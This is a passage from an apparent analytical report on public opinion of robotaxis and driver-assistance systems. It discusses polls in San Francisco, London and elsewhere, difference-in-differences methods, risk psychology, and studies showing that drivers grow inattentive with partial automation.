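GrowSF attributes the rise partly to familiarity. *Everybody loves Waymo*, its article on the results, says that supporters' top reason was safe driving. Asked to explain their support in their own words, 30% of the 539 supporters said the vehicles were safer than human drivers and 16% said they were safer than ride-shares. These answers could reflect what people had seen on the street or what they had read. GrowSF also concludes that the cars' performance won over the most vocal critics, but the two polls surveyed different people, so they can't establish this.

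In September 2023, San Franciscans were judging Cruise's robotaxis, which often stalled, as well as Waymo's. California suspended Cruise's permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and by 2025 residents were seeing mostly Waymo's cars. Some of the 23-point change may therefore come from the departure of an unpopular company rather than from familiarity.

A later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters included a middle option. It found that 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The middle option could explain the difference from the 67% support in GrowSF's poll without any drop in support. The two polls would match exactly if, when pressed, 25 of the 39 percentage points with mixed feelings leaned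 towards support and 11 leaned against.

The Chronicle also found that 54% of moderates but only 25% of progressives were positive about the cars. That 29-point gap is wider than the gap between people inside and outside Waymo's areas, and it is between people who live in the same city and see the same cars. Former transport chief Jeffrey Tumlin told the Chronicle that progressives are naturally more suspicious of technology that threatens jobs.

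Waymo's vehicles have been in Phoenix since 2016, but the polls there can't be used to track opinion over time. Montilla (2019) found in a thesis that self-driving vehicles were popular in the area. Waymo's *Seeing is believing* then reported that nearly three in four of about 200 Phoenix residents supported the cars on local roads, and concluded that people who know more about the technology are more accepting of it. The poll included only people who described themselves as both informed about the technology and favourable to it, so it can't show whether knowledge affects support. It is a little surprising that about a quarter of this group did not support the cars. In *Phoenix mobility safety survey results 2022*, Waymo found that over half of respondents were willing to ride, but this survey asked a different question of a different sample.

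### Comparing changes instead of levels

National opinion can change while a city's residents are getting used to robotaxis. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of US adult citizens were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reported 32% in May 2026. In a city where a service launched between the two surveys, enthusiasm could have risen by seven percentage points even if the launch had no effect.

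Difference-in-differences compares the change in trust in a city where a self-driving service has launched with the change in a city still waiting for its service. This can separate the effect of the launch from trends that affect both cities, even when the cities start at different levels of trust. The figures in this invented example are the share of residents who trust self-driving vehicles.

| | Before the launch | A year later | Change |
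|---|---|---|---|
| City with the launch | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| City without | 25% | 31% | +6 |
| Gap between them | 15 | 21 | +6 |

A survey taken only at the end, like the one Kothari describes, would credit the service with 21 points. A pair of polls in the launch city alone, like GrowSF's, would credit it with 12. Difference-in-differences gives

(52 − 40) − (31 − 25) = 6 points.

The launch city may have started 15 points ahead because its residents were younger, richer or fonder of gadgets. The researcher doesn't need to know which, because any constant difference between the cities affects both of the launch city's figures equally and cancels out when she subtracts the earlier figure from the later one. Subtracting the second city's change then removes the national trend.

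The method assumes that, without the launch, trust would have risen by the same number of points in both cities. But if a poll a year earlier had found trust at 37% in the launch city and 25% in the other, that would mean trust was already rising by three points a year in the launch city and not changing in the other. Half of the six-point effect might then have occurred without the launch.

The estimate also depends on whether the researcher assumes that, without the service, trust would have risen by the same number of points in both cities or by the same proportion. Trust in the second city rose by 24% of its starting level. The same proportional rise would take the launch city from 40% to 49.6%, leaving only 2.4 points of its increase to attribute to the service. The choice of assumption matters less when the cities start with similar levels of trust.

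People in a city without a driverless taxi service may have used one elsewhere. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey of 400 likely voters in Denver in August 2026, before Waymo opened to the public there. Ten percent had already ridden in a driverless taxi, presumably mostly in other cities. If riding builds trust, such travellers raise it in cities without a service too, so a comparison with cities that have one will understate the effect.

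Local events can do the opposite. If a blackout strands hundreds of robotaxis during the year, the six points will include any harm this did to public opinion. Including it is arguably right if stranded cars are part of living with the service, but it makes the result a poor guide to opinion in a city with a more reliable power supply.

The estimated effect of six points could also be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 6.5 points with 800 people in each of the four polls. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 3,800 people per poll. City polls are rarely that large, which is a good reason to study many launches together.

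None of the city polls described here has all the figures needed for the full calculation. Kothari's compare places with and without the service on only one date, and GrowSF's cover only San Francisco, on two dates. A rough substitute is to compare San Francisco's 23-point rise with AAA's national poll, in which the share of people afraid to ride fell by seven points between January 2023 and January 2025. A national trend of that size probably wouldn't account for the whole rise. But people can be afraid to ride without opposing a service, and the comparison doesn't adjust for Cruise's departure.

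London could provide better evidence because YouGov surveyed 1,053 residents for the city's government in June 2026, before any commercial service had opened. The London Assembly's *YouGov survey finds opposition to the introduction of autonomous passenger vehicles* (2026) reports that 42% opposed the vehicles, 29% supported them and 29% said they were likely to use them. The most common worry was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%).

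The poll is a good baseline for a later one because its sponsor was a public body and its sample represents all adults in the city. Researchers would also need a baseline outside London. In January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads. A sample of that size should include over 600 Londoners. If YouGov repeats the question a year or two after a launch, it could compare the change in London with the change in the rest of Britain.

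Denver is in a similar position. In the August poll, 58% of voters said they were unlikely to use an autonomous taxi and 32% said they were likely to. Waymo planned to open there by the end of the year.

### Differences between countries

Countries differ in far more ways than cities within one country, so comparing countries gives weaker evidence about how seeing the vehicles affects opinion. The best international data come from the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes with no commercial interest in the vehicles. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed its results from 29 countries, most of them in Europe. People rated how comfortable they would be in a driverless car from 0 to 10, and on average 57% chose 3 or lower.

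Americans were more uncomfortable than average with self-driving vehicles, although the United States had more robotaxis than almost any of the other countries. The Japanese and South Koreans were more comfortable than average, and also more comfortable with a robot operating on them. This looks more like a general attitude to machines than a response to robotaxis.

Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, with the rest lying between people in the same country. Even this small share allows for large gaps between countries. If it is 6%, and 57% of people in a typical country are uncomfortable, then about two-thirds of countries would have between 46% and 68% of people uncomfortable. Still, knowing someone's country would help little in guessing what that person thinks.

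Distrust was strong in Britain before any driverless taxi service existed there. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 adults, 79% trusted driverless taxis not very much or not at all, and 85% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. Britons were also the most uneasy in YouGov's eight-country poll of November 2026. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners felt uncomfortable but tended to believe the vehicles would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. A safe record in London might convince people who hold both views that the vehicles are safe before it makes them feel comfortable.

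People in China seem much keener. Kennedys' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* reports that 63% of people there supported fully autonomous vehicles, compared with 45% in Singapore and 28% in the UK. The law firm's poll of over 6,000 people in six territories is an older one, probably from before robotaxis were common in Chinese cities. If so, China's enthusiasm came before robotaxis were common and may have made it easier for companies to launch there. The poll covers no European country except the UK, and the 29-country survey includes neither China nor the UK, so they offer little basis for comparing China with Europe as a whole.

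### How Waymo became less liked and more considered

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) reported that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined while consideration of it had accelerated. Impression is the share of people who feel positive about a brand minus the share who feel negative. Consideration is the share who would think of using the brand when they next need that kind of service.

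Waymo's impression score can fall while more people consider riding, because the two measures can depend on different people. Suppose that among 100 Americans, 20 like Waymo, 10 dislike it and 70 have no opinion, and 8 would consider riding. Waymo then opens in several new cities and appears in the news more often. The original 20 still like it, and 4 more now do too, but 20 dislike it and 56 have no opinion. The impression score, which is likes minus dislikes, has fallen from +10 to +4, while the number who would consider riding has risen from 8 to 13.

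Consideration also depends on whether the service is available. A woman who has always liked the idea of robotaxis has little reason to consider Waymo until it opens in her city. When it does, she will raise the consideration score even though her trust hasn't changed. The two scores can also diverge for the same person. A man might think less of the company after one of its cars blocks his street, but still book a ride because it arrives sooner than an Uber.

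A growing number of customers doesn't necessarily mean that public trust is growing. YouGov could learn more by comparing the scores of people inside and outside Waymo's service areas. If impression is falling mainly outside them, news is the likelier cause, whereas a fall mainly inside them may be a reaction to the cars.

### How contact can sour opinion

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

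People who saw a stalled robotaxi had good reason to think worse of the vehicles, even if no robotaxi hit anyone. Most of the harm from a stalled robotaxi also falls on people outside the car, who don't benefit from the ride. This could be why seeing the vehicles and riding in them affect opinion differently. However, Batur and Pendyala's national survey found only a small difference in comfort, with 24.7% of adults comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car and 22% comfortable walking or cycling near one.

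Smaller obstructions are more common. Axios reports that a Waymo in Denver spent about an hour making U-turns around roadworks before stopping in a traffic lane. Austin has received dozens of complaints about cars stalling, speeding and crashing, and others about cars illegally passing school buses. San Franciscans complain about robotaxis parking in bike lanes, and Tumlin points out that the cars add to traffic by driving around empty part of the time.

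Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, expects anxiety about the cars to fade with exposure, as it did with elevators that had no operator. He may be right about fear, but congestion gets worse as more cars arrive, and people who no longer fear robotaxis can still be annoyed when one stops in a bike lane.

Fear of job losses is another reason for opposition that a good driving record won't remove. A driver can even oppose robotaxis because they are safe, since that makes them stronger competitors. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* describes a study of 4,631 US adults in late 2021, in which 85% expected ride-hailing and delivery workers to lose their jobs if the vehicles came into widespread use. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that people in Britain fear job losses most. Few of these respondents could have seen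 a robotaxi, so contact didn't create the worry, but it may increase it for drivers who start losing fares. Unions that represent drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter limits on robotaxis in California.

Some residents may also resent being part of a test they never agreed to, though the evidence for this is thinner. In Pittsburgh, 19% of BikePGH's respondents disapproved of the city's use as a proving ground in 2019, and 74% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. People can want a say without feeling resentful, but a company can make them resentful by withholding information. At a public hearing on the blackout in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

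## Understanding safety measures and accepting risk

If Waymo had told San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, they would have known more about how the company keeps its robotaxis safe, but they would still have had to decide whether the city should put up with them. Anyone who forms a view of self-driving vehicles makes at least three judgements, and most surveys record only one or two.

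| Judgement | A typical question | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the vehicle safe | What happens if a camera fails? | A good explanation |
| How likely harm is | How often do these cars injure someone? | Crash records |
| Whether the risk is acceptable | Is it worth it, for me or for my street? | Who benefits, who had a choice, what the alternatives are |

Suppose robotaxis take a short cut down a retired railway engineer's street. She knows they combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so one kind of sensor can detect what another misses. She also knows that the company rehearses rare situations in simulation and that remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. She has read the crash figures and thinks a robotaxi is less likely to hurt her than an ordinary taxi.

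She still won't ride in a self-driving car, because if it stops somewhere awkward she wants a driver in front of her rather than a voice from a call centre. She also wants the cars off her street, because children play there, the passengers live elsewhere, and nobody asked her. Learning more about lidar would not change either objection.

Facts about safety could still matter to her. A neighbour might argue that passing robotaxis are safer for the children than human drivers, which is a good argument only if the robotaxis replace ordinary cars instead of adding to the traffic. Her grandson, who has never heard of lidar, takes a robotaxi to work because it is cheap. A survey would record her as familiar with the technology but opposed to it, and him as unfamiliar but in favour.

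### Does distrust come from ignorance?

Many people who promote a new technology assume that if the public understood it better, they would agree with the experts and accept it. Sociologists of science call this the deficit model. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) describe it in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* as the belief that resistance to technology rests on "ignorance, superstition and fear".

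Versions of the idea are common in the self-driving industry. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* reports interviews in which developers treated the public as a problem, whether as bad drivers, unpredictable pedestrians or irrational sceptics. One spoke of "educating the public", and an engineer expected the cars to do this by preventing people from driving recklessly. *Social Perception of Autonomous Mobility*, on public-transport pilot projects in Switzerland, suggests a milder version, that trials can overcome people's initial aversion and reduce their biases. PAVE and AAA also recommend education.

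The best-known critic of the deficit model is the sociologist Brian Wynne. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), he studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive caesium fell after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The government restricted sheep sales, and its scientists expected to lift the restrictions within weeks. But they had relied on how caesium behaves in clay, and the hills had acid, peaty soil, so the restrictions lasted for years. Farmers came to distrust them because the scientists had got this wrong and ignored what the farmers knew about their own land. Teaching the farmers radiation physics would not have addressed the reason for their distrust.

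The cyclists on Pittsburgh's Railroad Street were in a similar position, since they knew how a rider has to cross the tracks there. A company that dismissed their complaints as ignorance would have missed useful information about its own cars.

In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) apply the criticism to self-driving vehicles. They describe a standard model of public engagement in which awareness leads to acceptance and acceptance leads to adoption. They fault this model partly for treating people as future users rather than as citizens. Besides deciding whether to book a ride, citizens can ask whether the city should allow the service, on which streets, and in exchange for what.

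Stilgoe makes the same case in an article on a public dialogue that the British government commissioned. He warns that badly governed vehicles could bring more congestion and less liveable cities, and that developers are using public roads as laboratories. Even someone who understands the software perfectly can have these worries. The government's aims for the dialogue were mixed. In its report, the Department for Transport wanted the technology "developed in a way that people can trust", which makes developers responsible for earning trust, but it also presented public trust as the way to secure the technology's promised benefits.

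### The case for knowledge

The deficit model's defenders are partly right. Some distrust probably rests on factual mistakes, such as counting Autopilot crashes against self-driving vehicles. Correcting that mistake could reasonably improve a person's opinion of robotaxis, and it would be odd to call the correction condescending.

Sturgis and Allum (2004) also objected to the way surveys had become associated with the deficit model and interviews with its critics. They used survey data to test ideas from both sides, and concluded that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science but interacts with other influences in ways the simple deficit model leaves out.

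Allum and colleagues then combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, all carried out since 1989. Most measured knowledge with a short quiz on textbook facts, with true-or-false items such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria". They measured general attitudes by asking, for example, whether science and technology make life easier and more comfortable. After allowing for several confounders, Allum and colleagues found a small positive correlation between general knowledge and general attitudes. The correlation varied little between cultures, but more between fields of science.

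If the correlation between knowledge and attitude is small, education can change attitudes only slightly, even if knowledge is the cause. If the correlation were 0.1, for example, a course that moved an average person into the top sixth of the population for knowledge would move their attitude only from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The link is at least widespread. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it in all but one of 144 countries, whether they tested people's knowledge or asked them to rate it themselves. The evidence on driver assistance is less consistent, as DeGuzman and Donmez found that self-rated knowledge predicted trust but tested knowledge did not.

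Attitudes to science in general are a poor guide to attitudes to robotaxis, though. The engineer would happily agree that technology makes life easier. The earlier research that Allum and colleagues review gives mixed results for particular technologies:

- In Britain, people who knew more science were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to research on human embryos.
- People who knew less about genetics saw more risk in medical biotechnology, but knowledge made no such difference for genetically modified food.
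- In one study of agricultural biotechnology, people with high knowledge held both the most positive and the most negative views.

In the last case, learning more may have made people surer of their opinions without pushing them all in one direction. If the same happens with self-driving vehicles, an education campaign could leave fewer people unsure without changing the balance between supporters and opponents.

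### When the vehicle explains what it is doing

These are all correlations, and they can't show whether an explanation changes anybody's mind. Experimenters can test that by switching explanations on and off. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a driving simulator built around a real Nissan, which behaved like a Level 4 vehicle. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, in varying order:

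- On one drive, the car never explained itself.
- On another, it spoke seven seconds before it acted, for instance to say that an oversized vehicle was blocking the road and it was slowing down.
- On another, it gave its explanation within a second after acting.
- On another, it explained what it wanted to do and asked for permission.

People trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. When Du and colleagues averaged the drives with explanations before the action and those with explanations after it, trust was not clearly higher than on the drive with no explanation, so the timing seems to have mattered more than the information. Anxiety did not differ significantly between any of the drives, but it averaged only 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, so there was little to reduce.

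Du and colleagues' list of events shows a weakness in the experiment, because each kind of drive included different unexpected events. The car that explained its actions afterwards had to avoid a truck that stopped abruptly, while the car that explained them beforehand met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. Some of the difference in trust could therefore be due to the truck rather than to the timing of the explanation.

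Du and colleagues also summarise four earlier experiments with less automated cars, by Koo and colleagues (2015 and 2016), Forster and colleagues (2017) and Körber and colleagues (2018).

| Experiment | Timing of the explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Koo, 2015 | Before | People accepted the car more if it told them why it was acting |
| Koo, 2016 | Before | Anxiety fell, and sense of control rose |
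| Forster, 2017 | Before | Trust rose |
| Körber, 2018 | After | People felt they understood more, but trust did not clearly rise |
| Du, 2019 | Before | Trust rose, but anxiety did not clearly change |
| Du, 2019 | After | Neither clearly changed |

Understanding, trust and anxiety did not reliably change together. In Körber's experiment, the car explained why it had just asked the human to take over, so people learned about something the car couldn't handle. A large increase in trust would have been surprising. In Du's experiment, people who trusted the car more tended to be less anxious, but the correlation was weak (−0.32), and the explanations that raised trust left anxiety roughly unchanged. None of the five experiments measured all three outcomes in the same people, so doing that would be the obvious next step.

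More information isn't always better. In Koo's 2015 experiment, people who heard what the car was doing but not why drove the least safely. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving*, an AI coach taught 41 novices to drive on a simulated racetrack, and how well they learned depended partly on whether the explanations overloaded them.

Participants gave the car that asked permission lower trust ratings than the one that simply announced its plans, and they thought it less intelligent. When they ranked the four drives by trust, though, the two came out about equal. The lower ratings were the most surprising result, because asking permission let people veto the car's decisions, and most Americans in AAA's 2020 poll wanted to be able to take over. Du and colleagues suggest that asking made the car look unsure of itself, and that having to judge each situation quickly was a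 burden. A veto over a lane change may also be a poor substitute for the way out in an emergency that people told AAA they wanted.

### Dread, unfamiliarity, control and choice

Control is one of several features, besides the likelihood of death, that affect how people judge a risk. The classic study is *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues. The engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to use statistics on what society already tolerated to infer which risks people accept. Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked people directly, an approach that became known as the psychometric account of risk.

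Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said how much risk would be acceptable for each. They also rated each risk on nine features, such as how voluntary it was, how much control people had over it, how new it was and how much dread it caused. They considered most of the current risks too high, and would accept more risk from activities that brought more benefit. The nine features reduced to two broad dimensions, which helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Slovic later called the main dimensions dread risk and unknown risk.

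Familiarity can change some of these features much more than others.

| Feature | In the case of robotaxis | Can familiarity change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Few people have ridden in one | Yes, almost by definition |
| Dread | People picture a machine killing someone | Partly, though one vivid crash could bring it back |
| Control | A passenger can't steer or brake | Hardly, although regular riders learn how to call for help |
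| Voluntariness | A passenger chooses the risk, but a pedestrian doesn't | No |

The last row is the main reason to expect that riding in self-driving vehicles and sharing the road with them affect acceptance differently. Pedestrians who often encounter robotaxis may no longer find them strange, but they still haven't agreed to share the road with them. A city could give pedestrians a say by holding a vote or keeping robotaxis off certain streets. A company could give passengers more control by fitting a prominent stop button, which would do more than letting them get used to riding without one.

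The research that Naiseh and colleagues review broadly fits this account. In Japan, unfamiliarity and dread both shaped how risky people thought self-driving vehicles were, and a meta-analysis found that familiarity can lower perceived risk. Among German drivers, experience was associated with less perceived risk in general but did not change their worries about what companies do with their data. That makes sense, because passengers can see the car brake for a cyclist but not what happens to their trip data. In London, only 17% of residents told the Greater London Authority in June 2026 that they would trust the companies to collect and analyse personal data.

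Park and colleagues tested a version of the psychometric account on 2,000 South Koreans in July 2019. People's acceptance of self-driving vehicles depended on their knowledge (meaning familiarity, not expertise), the risks they perceived, the technology's image, and how they responded when they imagined being a taxi driver. A taxi driver and a passenger can agree on how safe a robotaxi is and still disagree about whether to allow it, because the driver could lose their livelihood.

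### How much safer do the vehicles have to be?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tested whether people would accept a self-driving vehicle as soon as it was slightly safer than a human driver, as they would if they judged risk only by its size. They gave 499 people scenarios with different frequencies of traffic harm, from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, and recorded how many people accepted each one. More people accepted the harm when it was rarer. Liu and colleagues then compared how frequent the harm from each kind of vehicle could be for the same share of people to accept it.

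People tolerated self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% less risk. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of the present one.

The two figures come from the same survey, and the gap between them shows how much a "required" level of safety depends on whether researchers ask what people would tolerate or what would satisfy them. Respondents also give up nothing by asking for more safety. Someone who demands a hundredfold improvement in a survey might still take a robotaxi because it is cheaper, without checking its crash rate.

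Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated the reasons for these demands in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, using three experiments with 4,566 people. They point to an aversion to algorithms and to most drivers' belief that they are better than average. If a woman believes she has half the average driver's risk of crashing, a vehicle that halves the average risk would not, by her own estimate, make her any safer. Her demand for a much safer vehicle is reasonable given that belief, though she may be wrong about her own driving.

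In a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, 65% said that a car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 72% said the same of a car they were driving themselves. Only 7% and 8%, respectively, chose the driverless car. Most respondents therefore believed that driverless cars were less safe than an average driver. Someone who refuses to ride for that reason is holding the cars to the same standard as human drivers, not a higher one, and evidence about crashes might persuade her.

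Advocates argue that a high safety threshold leads to more deaths. Vehicles only twice as safe as human drivers would halve the number of deaths if they replaced every driver, and each year of waiting for a better vehicle would forgo that reduction. The arithmetic is strong, but it assumes that the vehicles would replace human drivers and not just add trips. The argument also treats all deaths as interchangeable. Some of the people killed by the vehicles would have been safe with human drivers, and they may never have agreed to the change. The psychometric account predicts that many people will care about this, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong to.

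### Allowing the vehicles and riding in them

Survey data from Horowitz and colleagues suggests that acceptance depends on more than safety, since respondents were less willing to ride in self-driving vehicles than to support them. Willingness to ride averaged 2.14 in 2018 and 2.19 in 2020, about 0.2 points below support in both years.

People who had used ride-hailing apps scored higher on both support for self-driving vehicles (2.75) and willingness to ride in them (2.54). Their willingness to ride was still about 0.2 points lower than their support.

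The 2020 survey also shows that many people accept a risk that worries them. Among the 933 people who answered the question about ride-hailing, about 51% supported self-driving vehicles and 41% would ride in one, but only 19% were unconcerned about safety. Even if every unconcerned person was a supporter, at least 31% of the sample supported the vehicles despite some concern. By the same reasoning, at least 22% would ride in one despite some concern. Some of these people may have been only slightly concerned, but their acceptance didn't depend on feeling certain that the vehicles were safe.

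More recent polls do not show the same gap between support and use.

| Survey | Support the vehicles | Would ride |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues, US, 2020 | 51% | 41% |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 | 31% | 36% |
| Greater London Authority, June 2026 | 29% | 29% |

YouGov's 36% includes the 4% who had already ridden in a self-driving vehicle, some of whom may not want to do so again. Even so, there is no sign that Americans were more willing to allow the vehicles than to use them.

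The wording probably explains much of the change. Horowitz and colleagues asked about support for self-driving vehicles in general, while YouGov asked about allowing driverless taxis "in your city or town", and the London question was about introducing them there. It is easier to support a technology in general than a taxi service in your own town, which brings traffic and affects local drivers. The older gap may have reflected how close the vehicles would be to respondents more than the difference between policy and personal use.

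The May poll also measured people's estimate of the risk separately from their willingness to take it. Only 19% thought a driverless car was at least as safe to ride in as one driven by an average person, yet 36% would ride in one or had done so. So at least 17% of adults were willing to ride, or had ridden, without believing that it was as safe. Answers to another question in the poll, about the advantages of a driverless taxi, suggest why. The most popular answer was not having to tip (45%), and only 17% chose fewer accidents.

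Objections weren't all about safety either. As disadvantages, 59% chose technical malfunctions, and exactly as many chose job losses for human drivers.

### What Londoners and other Britons say

YouGov found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars, yet tend to expect them to match human drivers one day. This does not prove that people can consider a risk small and still refuse it, because a Londoner who thinks the cars are dangerous now but will be safe in 2040 has an ordinary reason to feel uncomfortable today.

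A pollster could separate the two only by asking people how comfortable they would be if the cars were as safe as human drivers. The March 2026 poll came close by asking Americans to assume that robotaxis were completely safe, and trust was still limited.

Most Londoners would be comfortable riding self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. This suggests they are not uneasy about automation as such. Familiarity may be part of the reason they are comfortable, since the Docklands Light Railway has run trains without a driver in a cab since 1987. But trains run on rails, away from cyclists and parked vans, so people could reasonably think them safer even if they had never seen one. The preference for having staff aboard fits the psychometric account better than it fits a simple estimate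 of crash risk, because an attendant doesn't steer the train but can help if something goes wrong.

In a YouGov survey in Britain in October 2025, 85% of respondents said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. 6% would choose the driverless taxi, and 6% had no preference. The question measures preference but not how many people would refuse a driverless taxi, since someone who prefers a human driver may still be willing to use either.

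Other answers in the same poll show that trust, comfort and preference are separate. While 17% of Britons trusted driverless taxis a great deal or a fair amount, only 6% would choose one, so at least 11% had some trust in them but did not put them first. In addition, 34% said they would be comfortable riding in one, most of them only in good weather. Even if everyone who gave no opinion on trust was comfortable, at least 13% of Britons would be comfortable riding in a taxi that they trusted little or not at all.

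Holding the price equal also removes one of the main reasons people take robotaxis, as the low fares in Wuhan suggest. A pollster could offer Britons the driverless taxi at 10% less, then 20%, then 50%, and record the discount at which each person switched. Those who switched at 10% would mostly have a mild preference for a human driver, and those who still refused at 50% would have an objection that low fares are unlikely to overcome.

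## When confidence exceeds what the vehicle can do

Whether more trust in self-driving vehicles is better depends on what the vehicle can do, though campaigns to build trust usually assume that it is. Someone who relies on a car in situations it can't handle may be in more danger than someone who never trusted it. Most of the evidence on this comes from driver assistance systems, because many people have used them for long enough to stop paying attention.

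### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. According to Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) in *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, trusting the system more than its abilities warrant (over-trust) can lead to misuse, and trusting it less than they warrant (under-trust) can lead to disuse.

| | The system can handle the situation alone | The system can't |
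|---|---|---|
| **The person relies on it** | Calibrated trust: a passenger reads in the back of a robotaxi with a good record on those streets | Over-trust: a driver answers email while lane keeping steers |
| **The person doesn't** | Under-trust: a tired man drives himself home because he thinks a robotaxi with a better record than his is dangerous | Calibrated distrust: a driver switches lane keeping off when snow covers the markings |

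One person could make all four judgements in a week, depending on the vehicle and the road.

### Why uneventful miles mislead

Watching a car steer itself takes effort, and on a smooth journey the effort seems wasted. If a lane-keeping system makes a dangerous mistake once every 20,000 miles, a new owner who uses it for 1,000 miles has a 95% chance of seeing none. As a rough rule, after *n* miles without a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* per mile, so after 1,000 such miles she can't rule out a mistake every 330 miles.

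Drivers learn more from failures that happen often. In 2025, AAA's engineers tested driver assistance in five cars in heavy traffic. AAA Mountain West Group's *AAA Study Reveals Drivers Intervene Roughly Every 9 Minutes in Heavy Traffic* (2025) reports a notable event every nine minutes on average, most often another car cutting in or poor lane centring. A commuter in that traffic would soon learn to keep watching the road, but on an open motorway, where such systems work best, she might go months without a reminder to do so.

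### Drivers observed for a month

In one study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten people a Volvo with a driver-assistance system called Pilot Assist for about a month to see how their attention changed. By the end, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS issued these corrected figures after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video. The sample is too small for the exact multiples to be reliable.

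A larger study lent the same model to 29 people in three groups. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that two groups were more likely to be distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which researchers had recruited from frequent highway drivers, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that heavy use where the system performs well may bring on distraction sooner, but this is only a possibility because the groups also had different versions of the software.

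In one study, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it on. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while reminders that escalated to stronger alarms became 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the reminders escalated. They also looked away from the road and did other things more often around the time of the alerts.

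These studies followed the same people over time, so they avoid the main problem with surveys that compare owners with non-owners. In the larger Volvo study, researchers also compared attention with the system on and off. If drivers had just become more relaxed in front of the cameras, they would have been more distracted in both conditions, so that can't easily explain the result.

Growing trust may not explain the inattention. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) also found that drivers did more unrelated activities as they gained experience with automation, but their trust in it did not seem to influence their attention. Looking away may simply become a habit when nothing bad happens. The same drivers showed some judgement about when to switch the automation on, as they were less likely to use it where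 driving was riskier.

Owners describe themselves as more attentive than these studies suggest. In the 2021 survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 88% agreed that they monitored their car's performance most of the time. People may not notice how often they look away, or may not want to admit it. Newer systems might also keep drivers more attentive than the 2017 Volvo and the 2020 Tesla did. Tesla has since added a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

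### Misleading names

IIHS also surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three driver-assistance systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

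IIHS suggests that the names contribute, because "Autopilot" brings aircraft to mind while "ProPILOT Assist" presents the system as a helper. But Super Cruise has the highest figure, and its name suggests little more than good cruise control. Its design and advertising may matter more. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, and *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* cautions that the results may not generalise.

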